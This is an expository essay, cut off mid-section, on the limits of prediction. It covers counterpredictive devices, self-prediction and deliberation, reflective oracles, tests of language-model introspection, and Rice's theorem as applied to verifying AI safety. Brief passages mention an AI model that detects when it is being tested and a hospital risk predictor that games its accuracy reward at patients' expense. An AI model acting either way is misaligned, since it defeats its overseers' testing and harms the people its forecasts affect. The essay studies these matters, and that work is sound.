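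The number of predictors also limits this ability. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) notes that an agent can be sure of proving every predictor wrong only if it has more options than predictors. If one friend tells Ana she will order tea, another tells her she will order coffee, and she has to order one of them, one friend will be right.

For most ways an agent could respond to predictions, at least one prediction would still be correct after the agent heard it. Rummens and Cuypers write $f$ for the agent's response, so a correct prediction has to satisfy $P = f(P)$. With two options, there are only four ways to respond: always choose 0, always choose 1, do what the predictor says, or do the opposite. Only the last leaves the equation without a solution. With $n$ options, the share of possible ways to respond that rule out a correct prediction is $(1 - 1/n)^n$,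 which never exceeds about 37%. This goes against Rummens and Cuypers' claim that such equations generally have no solution.

### Popper, Scriven and the time needed to compute

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics, no predictor inside the physical world could predict everything, because it could not fully predict itself. One of his arguments used Kurt Gödel's theorem that certain mathematical systems cannot settle every question they can state. Popper suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer such a question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a computer built to respond to every mathematical question with an error message would be easy to predict.

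Scriven described an agent who wants to prove a predictor wrong and can do so without hearing the prediction. If she has the same information as the predictor and can reason as well as it can, she can work out the prediction herself and then do something else. Scriven concluded that even complete information about her could not imply what she would do. He did not think this refuted determinism, because someone could still explain her choice afterwards by exact laws.

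David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected in 1966 that the predictor and the agent both need time to compute. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, and the agent has to work out the prediction, so each has to work through the other's computation. There may be no amounts of computing time that would let both of them finish.

Rummens and Cuypers answer that speed is irrelevant if the predictor has to commit to a prediction at a fixed time and the agent then sees it, because she only has to read one digit and doesn't have to simulate anything. This seems right for announced predictions. Lewis and Richardson's objection still counts against Scriven's version, where nobody announces the prediction and the agent has to do the whole calculation herself.

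Rummens and Cuypers also find a gap in Scriven's conclusion. The facts may imply what the agent will do even if the predictor cannot write it down correctly. An external predictor, who does not affect the world, could infer that the embedded predictor will write 0 and that the agent will then choose 1. The embedded predictor fails because its prediction is a physical event that helps cause the choice it is trying to predict.

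Rummens and Cuypers place their external predictor outside the universe, but their explanation also works for predictors inside it. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's orbit from within the same universe because their calculations have no noticeable effect on it. Similarly, Ana's friend can seal his guess in an envelope until she has ordered. Anyone who wants to forecast what a person or a machine will do can usually keep the forecast hidden in the same way, although this may be harder with an AI model that detects when it is being tested.

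### Ismael, Dorst and Gijsbers

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that no part of the world can hold all the information that fixes the future. In Newton's physics, a predictor with a list of every object and every force would also have to know that the list was complete, because an extra force could always change the outcome. Relativity adds a stricter limit, since nothing travels faster than light. Light covers about 18 million kilometres in a minute. Suppose the predictor has to commit itself at one minute to noon. A flash that starts almost 18 million kilometres away at that moment can reach the device by noon, but nobody near the device can know about it when the predictor commits.

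This rules out a perfect predictor of everything, but it hardly explains why people fail to predict a lamp right in front of them. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that a predictor might make a lucky guess about whatever it could not find out and still be unable to announce the lamp's colour correctly. Ismael does explain the lamp case, by arguing that the prediction interferes with what it predicts. This explanation would apply even if the predictor had all the information.

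Dorst uses the Humean view that laws of nature only summarise what happens to explain why a predictor that correctly guesses the complete state of the past must still go wrong. On this view, the prediction and the lamp's response are part of what the laws summarise. If the predictor was right about the past and calculated correctly, it must have been wrong about the laws, because no true summary of history could have led to that false prediction. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody someone is playing on a piano when the only way to guess is to play a note, which changes the melody.

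Dorst accepts that this explanation works only if the future does not exist yet, a view that seems to conflict with relativity. Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin think there is nothing to explain, because a perfect predictor and a working counterpredictive device cannot be combined in this way, just as no program can solve the halting problem.

The failure also has a simpler explanation. To calculate the lamp's colour from the past and the laws, the predictor has to calculate its own announcement, which depends on the result of the calculation. Syrakos applies this to a computer that simulates the room it stands in, itself included. The simulation gets stuck when the computer has to reveal its prediction, because it has not yet worked out that prediction. If the computer starts from a guess instead, each run contradicts the one before. A predictor could therefore guess both the past and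 the laws correctly and still have no correct prediction to announce, whatever the laws of nature turn out to be.

Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's work on computability. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Gijsbers thinks the predictor's location makes no difference. If an external predictor uses a step-by-step method that a machine in the world can also run, the machine can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite. The program $D$ does much the same in the proof that no program solves the halting problem.

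Syrakos objects that the halting problem is about unlimited time, whereas the paradox is about what a device will do at noon. But the diagonal argument also works with a deadline. If a prediction method always takes an hour, someone can write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite. But this program needs slightly more than an hour, so a predictor with two hours can run a copy and see what it does. Gijsbers's argument shows that no single method can predict every machine in time, though each machine might still be predictable by some method. This leads back to Lewis and Richardson's question of who has more time to compute.

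### Does the paradox help free will?

Takács assumes that no predictor could work out a free act in advance, and so treats a lack of complete predictability as necessary for free will. Some compatibilists have gone further and hoped the paradox shows that determinism leaves people some freedom. Syrakos would like people to have free will but thinks determinism excludes it, and denies that the paradox helps.

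He imagines a row of dominoes that will knock each other over, and a heavy block that can prop up the last one. The predictor must announce "it will fall" by propping up the last domino with the block, and "it will stand" by putting the block somewhere else. No announcement can be correct, because a correct one would require a propped-up domino to fall or an unsupported one to stand. That is impossible because the physical laws are strict, not because they leave the outcome open.

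Rummens and Cuypers agree that unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. But they think people may have a related ability that does matter, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control". People who learn of a prediction can go along with it or reject it, depending on what else they find out. For instance, they might change their plans if they discover that the predictor was trying to manipulate them.

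This ability is compatible with determinism, as Syrakos would have to admit, though he would not call it free will. It seems more valuable than the program's reflex because someone who has it responds to reasons. Such a person will do what others predict much of the time, since most predictions give nobody a good reason to act differently.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

A forecaster can sometimes publish a correct prediction by taking into account how people will react to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and in the same year Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed when this is possible. Let $x$ be the percentage that a pollster announces for a candidate, and $f(x)$ the percentage the candidate then gets. The forecast is self-consistent if

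$$f(x) = x.$$

If $f$ is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the vote, there is always at least one such forecast. The vote cannot be below the forecast when the forecast is 0%, and it cannot be above the forecast when the forecast is 100%. Somewhere in between, the two must be equal. (For forecasts of several numbers at once, the proof uses a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

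Suppose that after a forecast of exactly 50% a candidate would get 60% of the vote. For each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, she loses a quarter of a point, because some supporters decide that she can win without them. Then

$$f(x) = 60 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x - 50).$$

If a pollster announces that a candidate will get 60% of the vote, the forecast will be wrong, because she will then get only 57.5%. Let $f(x)$ be the share she gets when the pollster announces $x$. Solving $f(x) = x$ gives 58%. If the pollster announces 58%, the forecast lowers her share by two points, to exactly 58%.

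Scriven points out that this fails if a small change in the forecast can make the vote jump. Suppose another candidate would get 53%, but supporters making up 5 of those points will desert him if a forecast shows him winning. Any forecast above 50% then leaves him with 48%, and any other forecast leaves him with 53%, so no announced figure is correct. If only 2 points deserted, a forecast of 51% would be correct. Scriven adds that a single rich opponent could spoil even a self-consistent forecast by paying for the same research as the pollster and acting on it.

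A strict counterpredictor also relies on a jump in its response to the forecast. For example, a device could switch a lamp on if the announced probability of "on" is below 50%, and otherwise keep it off. The real probability of "on" is then 100% for any forecast below 50% and 0% for any other forecast, so it never matches the forecast.

Less careful ways of defying a forecast do not work. Scriven suggests that an agent could falsify statistical predictions too. If the predictor says that she will pick from a certain half of her options $r$% of the time, she can do so $(100 - r)$% of the time instead. But her actual rate then varies continuously with the predicted rate, and the two are equal at 50%, so a predictor who announces 50% will be right. That forecast gives very little information about her next choice, but she cannot falsify it without changing her policy.

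More than one forecast can also be self-consistent. Announcing that a bank is about to fail may start a run that makes it fail, while announcing that it is safe may keep it safe. A forecaster with a perfect record may therefore be deciding what happens, intentionally or not.

Researchers in machine learning call such predictions "performative", a term that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Predicting either 90% or 20% for this group would be wrong, because the patients get the extra care if the prediction is 90% and don't get it if the prediction is 20%.

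If developers reward the predictor only for accuracy, its best answer is 70%. The patients then just miss the threshold for extra care, so 90% of them die, and the prediction is only 20 points off. Any higher prediction would save most of them but be at least 50 points off. Hudson proposes asking several predictors what would happen with and without the extra care, and rewarding each only for being more accurate than the others. This makes the rewards zero-sum, so no predictor gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable result.

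### Matching pennies

An agent may want to be unpredictable for better reasons than stubbornness. In the game of matching pennies, Mia and Leo each show one side of a coin at the same time.

| | Leo shows heads | Leo shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mia shows heads | Mia wins $1 from Leo | Leo wins $1 from Mia |
| Mia shows tails | Leo wins $1 from Mia | Mia wins $1 from Leo |

Whichever sides the two players show, one of them would have done better by showing the other side. So no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, a situation where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

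They can reach an equilibrium by choosing at random. Suppose Leo shows heads with probability $p$. By showing heads, Mia wins an average of

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

dollars a round, and by showing tails she wins $1 - 2p$. If Leo shows heads 60% of the time, she can always show heads and make 20 cents a round. Only when $p$ is one half does she have nothing to exploit, and the same reasoning applies to Leo. In equilibrium each of them therefore shows heads half the time.

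Leo could even tell Mia his strategy without giving her an advantage, as long as she cannot predict the individual tosses. An onlooker who announces a 50% chance of heads will be right, and can be confident that neither player will win much per round on average in a long match.

An unpredictable player is even harder to counter when it has more options. In a Cold War example from Scriven, a defender who concentrates all its missiles on one city has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker picks one of two cities at random, the defender's overall chance is 37.5%. With five cities to pick from, the defender's chance falls to 15%.

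Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that rational opponents may never learn to predict each other. In their model, two players repeatedly play matching pennies, with each player's payoffs altered at the start by small random amounts unknown to the other. Each player can observe the other's past moves and use any method of learning. Even so, a substantial share of the time, at least one player's forecast of the other's next move will be far from the true probability.

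The argument is roughly that a rational player randomises only if both moves look equally good. With the altered payoffs, they look equally good only if the opponent shows heads with one exact probability, which depends on amounts the opponent does not know. So Mia and Leo will each nearly always have a definite best move. If both could predict well, Leo would foresee Mia's move and show the opposite side, but Mia would foresee that and match him. No pair of definite moves in matching pennies lets both players predict correctly and still choose their best move.

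The theorem applies only when rational players have opposed interests, are uncertain about what the other wants, and optimise perfectly. Foster and Young later showed that players who are only almost rational but keep testing hypotheses about each other can stay close to equilibrium most of the time.

### The gains from being predictable

In many other situations an agent does better if people can predict it. Drivers want others to know which side of the road they will use. Someone who makes a promise wants others to expect them to keep it. Suppose Ben can lend Ana $100, which she can turn into $300. She can then pay him $150 or keep everything. Ben gains on average only if the chance that she pays is above two thirds, because two thirds of $150 is $100. If he thinks she is equally likely to pay him or keep everything, he will not lend her the money, and she misses the chance to make $150.

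A person can want to be predictable in one respect and not in another. A poker player does not want her opponents to know when she is bluffing, but she wants them to know that she will pay her debts, because otherwise they will not play with her.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is a more extreme case. A player sees a closed box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. If a reliable predictor expected her to take only the closed box, it has already put $1 million inside. Otherwise, it has left that box empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about each kind of player, those who take only the closed box make $900,000 on average, and those who take both make $101,000.

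Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, because the closed box's contents are already fixed and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. But they can agree that a player does better if the predictor expects them to take only the closed box. Nozick adds that the predictor also leaves the closed box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random, so an unpredictable player misses out on the million too.

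If the second box is transparent too, the player can see what the predictor expects before she chooses. She could then behave like a counterpredictive device, taking both boxes if she sees the million and only the empty box if she does not. The predictor cannot be right about her, so her winnings depend on what it does when no prediction would be correct. If it leaves the second box empty, she proves it wrong but wins nothing.

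## Can an agent predict its own choices?

The player in the last version of Newcomb's problem could defy the predictor only because the transparent box showed her the prediction. An agent that could predict its own choices would not need the box, because it could work out what it was about to do and then do something else. Partly for this reason, several authors have argued that agents cannot predict themselves, at least while they are still deciding. Their arguments draw on the theory of computation or on what it means to deliberate.

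### Lloyd's theorem

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, calls anything that takes in information, processes it and makes a decision a "decider". Thermostats, dogs and people qualify. He considers yes-or-no decisions and assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the process behind them. If a decider has unlimited time, the halting problem applies, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether the decider will reach a decision.

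Real deciders run out of time, so Lloyd adds a deadline. If a decider has not answered after $T$ steps, that counts as "no". The deadline may be longer for longer programs and questions. Anyone can now find out what a decider will do by running it until the deadline. Lloyd asks whether some general method could always give the answer by then.

Every decider's program is a string of symbols, so we can number the deciders and use these numbers as questions too. Let $f(d,k)$ be the answer decider $d$ gives to question $k$ by the deadline, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose some program also computes $f$ by the deadline.

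1. Build a decider $g$ that takes a number $k$, works out what decider $k$ answers when the question is its own number, and answers the opposite: $g(k) = 1 - f(k,k)$.
2. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so $g$ also meets the deadline. It is therefore one of the numbered deciders. Call its number $n$.
3. Put question $n$ to $g$. By construction, it answers $1 - f(n,n)$. But $f(n,n)$ is the answer that decider $n$ gives to question $n$, and decider $n$ is $g$. So $f(n,n) = 1 - f(n,n)$, which is impossible.

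No such program exists, so any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. (Strictly, $g$ needs a few more steps than $f$ to copy its input and reverse the answer, so a general method might still finish those few steps before the deadline.) Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, whose 1965 proof Lloyd adapts, showed that a program can compute $g$ in about $T^2$ steps, which is about a trillion steps for a deadline of a million.

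Lloyd then applies the argument to a decider that can simulate any decider, including itself. If someone asks it about its own decisions, it cannot always answer by the deadline, although it can always make the decisions by then.

The theorem shows that no single method can quickly predict every decider, but many particular deciders are easy to predict. For example, a program might analyse chess positions until its deadline and then answer "yes" whatever it found. Anyone who has read its last line knows the answer at once. Lloyd therefore goes too far when he concludes that nobody can take a short cut through a decision, and that predicting people takes on average at least as much computation as they use themselves. His proof establishes only that some predictions must be slow, so it doesn't support a claim about the average.

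Lloyd provides a good counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

### Why people feel free

Lloyd presents the theorem as an explanation of why people feel free. Deciders in general cannot know what they will decide until they have thought it through, whether or not physics is deterministic. He says a compatibilist can take this as justifying a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can take it as explaining an illusion.

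Lloyd's "Turing test" therefore tests whether someone *believes* that they have free will. Deciders ask themselves four questions. Am I a decider? Do I reason in a way that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I simulate my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part? Can I predict my own decisions? Anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that they are free. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd suggests that a phone's operating system could pass, since it has to run its algorithms to determine how it will allocate memory. He adds that passing does not require consciousness.

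The lunches raise a doubt about this explanation too. Lloyd felt free while making a choice that his wife could easily predict, and he could surely have predicted it himself if he had thought about his previous visits. His feeling that anything was possible cannot have come from the choice being hard to predict. It seems more likely that he was thinking about the food and not his own habits.

### Bets on one's own choice

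According to the philosopher Isaac Levi's view, Lloyd should not have believed that there was a 95% chance he would order the chile rellenos while he was still weighing up the menu. Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". In its weak form, the thesis is that people who are choosing between options cannot be certain which they will choose. In its strong form, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn both defend, they should not assign any probabilities to their options, not even 50%. Levi allows people to assign probabilities to other people's choices and to their own future ones.

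One argument for the strong thesis uses bets. Suppose Ana would pay up to $90 for a ticket that pays $200 if it rains tomorrow, and would also sell such a ticket for $90. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 45%, and many philosophers treat this as the probability she assigns to rain.

Now suppose the ticket is about her own order, and that tea is worth $4 more to her than coffee. Someone offers her a ticket for $10 that pays $15 if she orders coffee. She should buy it and order coffee, because the $5 profit more than makes up for missing the tea. If the ticket costs $4 and pays $6, the profit is only $2, so she should refuse it and order tea. Both tickets cost two thirds of their prize, yet she accepts one and refuses the other. Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for ordering coffee, and therefore assigns it no probability.

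In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) reconstructs Spohn's argument with these numbers and objects that it assumes too much, because buying the ticket is not the same as deciding to order coffee. If Ana doubts at all that she will order it, she may refuse even the first ticket. If she has no doubt, she is already predicting her own choice with certainty, which even the weak thesis rules out.

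In Levi's version of the argument, Ana can buy a ticket for $P$ dollars that pays $10 if she orders tea. She decides about the ticket and the drink together, so she has four options. The table shows what each is worth to her, compared with ordering tea without the ticket.

| | Ana orders tea | Ana orders coffee |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the ticket | $10 - P$ | $-4 - P$ |
| She refuses the ticket | $0$ | $-4$ |

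At any price up to $10, buying the ticket and ordering tea is at least as good as anything else she can do. The highest price she should pay is therefore the full $10 prize, which makes her betting rate for tea 100%. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will order tea. But by the weak thesis, she can't be choosing between two drinks if she is certain which she will order, so coffee is not an option. The same would be true of every inferior option, so principles of rational choice would have no options to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have probabilities for her options.

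Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow truck may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but would not accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, Ana may be willing to order tea and buy the $10 ticket, but the ticket alone is a bad buy if she has any doubt that she will order tea. Levi (2007) answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that this doubt does not arise in his example, because she controls both the order and the purchase. If she treats her order as something she can only wait for, she has stopped deliberating about it.

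Levi also says that critics have misunderstood the scope of his claim. He accepts that people can coherently assign probabilities to their options, but considers such probabilities useless for deciding what to do.

Levi and Spohn seem right that bets cannot measure these probabilities in the usual way, because a bet on one's own act is also a reason to perform it or not. But that doesn't show that the probabilities don't exist. A hot thermometer can warm the water in a small cup and give a misleading reading, but the water had a temperature before the thermometer went in. Rabinowicz and the philosopher Jim Joyce draw the same conclusion about probability. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes Joyce as saying that the probabilities are merely "difficult to measure".

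Rabinowicz designs a bet that gives the agent no reason to act either way. Lloyd could agree on a price for a ticket that pays $10 if he orders the chile rellenos, without knowing whether he will have to buy the ticket or sell it. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance he will order them. At a price of $8, he might have to sell a ticket worth $9 to him, and at $9.50 he might have to buy one. If he wants to avoid an expected loss in either case, he will agree only to $9, which reveals his 90% estimate. Rabinowicz concedes that this works only if Lloyd has no idea which side of the bet he will get, which would be very unusual.

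### What use are the probabilities?

Spohn also has a simpler argument. People choose the option they like best, however likely they are to choose it, so probabilities for their own options are of no use in the decision.

Rabinowicz suggests two uses for assigning probabilities to one's own choices. Someone who thinks she is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option can save time by not considering it carefully. Probabilities can also explain why some decisions are unstable, as in the puzzle Death in Damascus. A man must spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and knows that Death is waiting in whichever city Death predicted he would choose. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, and the better Damascus looks. As he starts to lean towards Damascus, the same thing happens in reverse. To describe his predicament, we need to say how likely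 he thinks he is to go to each city.

Joyce goes further and holds that deliberation requires such beliefs. In his model, Ana grows more confident that she will decide on tea as she comes to see tea as the better option, and she decides by becoming certain. Becoming more confident of something because it looks attractive is ordinarily wishful thinking, but Joyce thinks it is legitimate here because beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. But he agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

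### How much of the dispute is about words

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that the strong thesis has strange consequences. Suppose a diner thinks this afternoon that there is a 50% chance he will order red wine tonight. By the strong thesis, he must lose this probability at seven, when he starts to consider the wine list, and he can't form a new one until he has chosen. Yet he learns nothing at seven that should change his estimate. The thesis also rules out probabilities for other events that depend on the choice. If someone is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, he cannot assign a probability to her worrying.

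In a second paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price answer that such gaps are common and harmless. Their example is Miss Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now walking round the garden thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, but she hasn't reached a new figure either. Deliberating about what to do might suspend a person's probabilities in the same way.

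The comparison works well for short decisions and less well for long ones. Hájek imagines someone who takes weeks to choose between jobs at two universities. Halfway through, one university raises its offer by $10,000. The candidate would naturally think that she is now more likely to go there, even while still deliberating. Liu and Price could say that she briefly stopped deliberating to make this prediction. If so, the strong thesis is compatible with people predicting their choices at almost any time before they make them.

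Liu and Price argue that the dispute between Levi and Joyce is mostly about words. Both think that Ana's leaning towards tea grows stronger as she deliberates, and that she need not base it on evidence about her past orders. Joyce counts this growing intention as a kind of belief, while Levi, like the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, does not. Liu and Price also point out that Ana could carry a phone that predicts her orders from her past purchases. If we count the phone as part of Ana, she can deliberate and predict at the same time.

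They do think the thesis is partly true. If someone asks Ana whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather, not her own mind. Similarly, if the owner of a guest house asks whether she will have toast this morning, she considers whether to have toast. If the owner then asks whether she *expects* to order toast, this seems to repeat the first question. Ana normally answers both by deciding. The owner would get a prediction only by asking about tomorrow.

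This explains well why people rarely predict a choice while they are making it, but it is less clear that they can't. Ana might sensibly answer, "I haven't decided yet, but I usually give in and order it."

### Difficult resolutions

An answer like Ana's matters more when the choice is hard to carry out. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova replies to Hájek with an example from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking about running a marathon, which would take months of training. She has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Alice had a similar problem when she could not promise to keep a friend's secret.

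Vavova compares this with a marathon that admits runners by lottery. If a woman who never misses training has a 30% chance of winning a place, she is as likely to run as the first woman, and a bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first woman can decide to keep training, which is not true of winning a lottery. If she treats her 30% chance like a lottery result, she misjudges what is up to her and may cause her own failure.

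Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. The woman's record is still relevant. Smokers who ignore how hard it is to quit, for example, may try at a stressful time and without support. It is less clear what the woman should believe about her chances. Vavova tentatively suggests that she might be more confident of success than the statistics alone justify, or might treat the 30% as a less reliable estimate than the lottery odds.

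The first suggestion looks too generous. Training was just as much up to her the previous times, and she usually gave up. It seems better for her to treat the 30% as a forecast of what will happen if she approaches this resolution like the others, and then to approach it differently, for example by finding a training partner. The prediction then helps her decide well, and she may have good reason to revise it once she has decided.

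### Askell on free choice and prediction

The philosopher Amanda Askell (2019) argues in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that if an agent is free to choose, neither the agent nor anyone else can always predict what it will do. She holds that this is true even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent does not choose at random.

Her example is a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a rebel called Bob. If Bob sees a prediction that he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it. If the prediction is below 50%, he does it. Askell finds three assumptions that cannot all be true:

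- Some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- Some process always does something other than what a prediction of its behaviour says.
- The second process can run with the first one's prediction as its input.

If Bob is free to rebel and can see the prediction, we must give up the first assumption. One might instead deny that he can rebel. Askell finds this implausible when someone else makes the prediction but more defensible when Bob makes it himself. If Bob inevitably knows what he is about to do between forming an intention and acting on it, he can never act against his own last prediction.

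Bob also seems to be a counterexample to Joyce's claim that it is always bad reasoning to treat the likelihood of an act as a reason for or against it. If Bob enjoys being contrary, being likely to do something gives him a reason not to do it.

Askell's claim is true, but it depends little on freedom, since a lamp wired to two buttons can do what Bob does. Askell recognises that the failures occur only where predictions affect the outcome, and concludes that her claim may not be much of a worry.

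### Programs that ask about themselves

Computer scientists meet the same problem when they try to describe ideal agents that can reason about everything in their world, including themselves. Suppose two programs play matching pennies and each can read the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. Even if a program could get an instant prediction of its own output, it could make that prediction wrong by outputting the opposite.

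Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this by allowing some answers to be random. Their oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. It takes a program $M$, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability $p$, and compares $p$ with the probability that $M$ outputs 1:

- if $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers 1;
- if $M$ outputs 1 with probability less than $p$, the oracle answers 0;
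- if the two are exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random.

$M$ may itself consult the oracle. The contrary program asks whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, and then reverses the answer:

$$M = 1 - O(M, \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

If $M$ were more than 50% likely to output 1, the oracle would answer 1 and $M$ would always output 0. If $M$ were less than 50% likely to output 1, the oracle would answer 0 and $M$ would always output 1. Both are contradictions, so the probability must be exactly 50%. The oracle can then answer by tossing a fair coin, which makes $M$ output 1 half the time, as required. Bob would defeat an announced forecast of 50%, because his response jumps from one act to the other at that point. The oracle avoids this by never announcing the probability and by randomising its answer at exactly the point where the jump occurs.

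Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. They also show that agents who use it to choose their best actions will play an equilibrium. In matching pennies, equilibrium requires randomness, which comes from the oracle's answers. However, no ordinary program could do the oracle's job in every case. The result shows that perfect reasoning about oneself is consistent, but not how to build an agent that does it.

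Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give self-prediction a larger role. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI predicts what it will observe after each action it might take, but it does not treat itself as part of the world it predicts. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. These agents are uncertain about themselves and learn what they tend to do much as they learn about everything else.

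The paper proves that idealised agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of one another, even though each is predicting agents that are predicting it. They can also cooperate in ways that AIXI-like agents cannot. If an agent thinks another is running a similar program, its own choice is evidence about what the other will do, so it may expect the other to cooperate if it cooperates itself. This may answer Spohn's complaint that probabilities for one's own options have no use, since here they help an agent predict others. The proofs do not show that agents with limited computing power can do the same.

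### Do language models know what they will do?

Researchers can test whether a language model predicts its own choices by asking it what it would do and then running it to find out. It is harder to show that a correct prediction comes from anything like self-knowledge, since the model might be guessing what most models would do.

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. The researchers trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better. Llama 70B was right about itself nearly half the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, was right about Llama less than a third of the time. When the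 researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, it continued to predict itself accurately. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, but the researchers could not reproduce it on more complex ones.

Later results are mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models without training them to predict themselves. The study asked the models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to the relevant text. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but the study found no evidence of this for any model.

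In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose one flat or loan over another according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet surroundings. The models could then report quite accurately how much weight they gave to each feature. Because the preferences were random, the models could not have worked them out from common sense.

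The three experiments tested different abilities, so they don't contradict one another. Together they suggest that models can learn to report some simple facts about their own behaviour, but that nobody should assume they have this ability without testing it. This is consistent with Lloyd's theorem, which allows quick and accurate answers about many particular decisions. For a single short prompt, anyone with a copy of the model can get a more reliable answer by running it. A model's forecasts of its own behaviour would be most useful for long tasks that are expensive to run, but the evidence that models can make such forecasts is weakest for those tasks.

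## What do undecidability results rule out for verification?

Running a copy of a program shows what it does with one input, but people who rely on a program often want to know whether it will ever do a certain thing, on any input and however long it runs. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program. The theorem is about all programs at once, while someone who wants a guarantee usually has one program in mind. Several recent papers nonetheless conclude from this and related results that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system.

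### A proof of Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program does, not on how its code is written. For example, "never deletes the backups" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

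Suppose that deleting the backups is a forbidden action, and that some checker $C$ always finishes and is always right:

$$C(p) = \begin{cases} \text{safe} & \text{if } p \text{ never deletes the backups},\\ \text{unsafe} & \text{if } p \text{ ever deletes them}.\end{cases}$$

We could then use $C$ to find out whether any program $p$ halts on any input $x$.

1. Write a new program $q$. It first runs $p$ on $x$ as a simulation, in which $p$ cannot touch the real backups. If the simulation ends, $q$ deletes the backups.
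2. If $p$ halts on $x$, then $q$ is unsafe. If $p$ runs for ever, $q$ never gets past the simulation, so it is safe.
3. Ask $C$ about $q$. The answer "unsafe" means that $p$ halts on $x$, and "safe" means that it does not.

No algorithm solves the halting problem, so $C$ cannot exist. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction in 2021 to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

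The same proof works for any other semantic property. Take an idle program that runs forever without doing anything, and let $r$ be a program that differs from it in whether it has the property. Let $q$ simulate $p$ on $x$ and then behave exactly like $r$. Then $q$ behaves like $r$ if $p$ halts on $x$ and like the idle program if it doesn't, so a perfect checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

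### Three short programs

Rice's theorem excludes a single algorithm that is always right about every program. It does not exclude a proof that a particular program is safe, or a checker that sometimes answers "cannot tell". Three programs show the difference. The first reports the temperature:

```
repeat for ever:
    read the thermometer
    print the temperature
```

The second does some arithmetic:

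```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    if n × n is more than 1,000,000, delete the backups
```

The third looks much the same:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes, delete the backups
```

The first program is safe because it contains no instruction that deletes anything. The second is unsafe because it deletes the backups when $n$ reaches 1,001, but someone who watched only the first thousand rounds would see nothing wrong.

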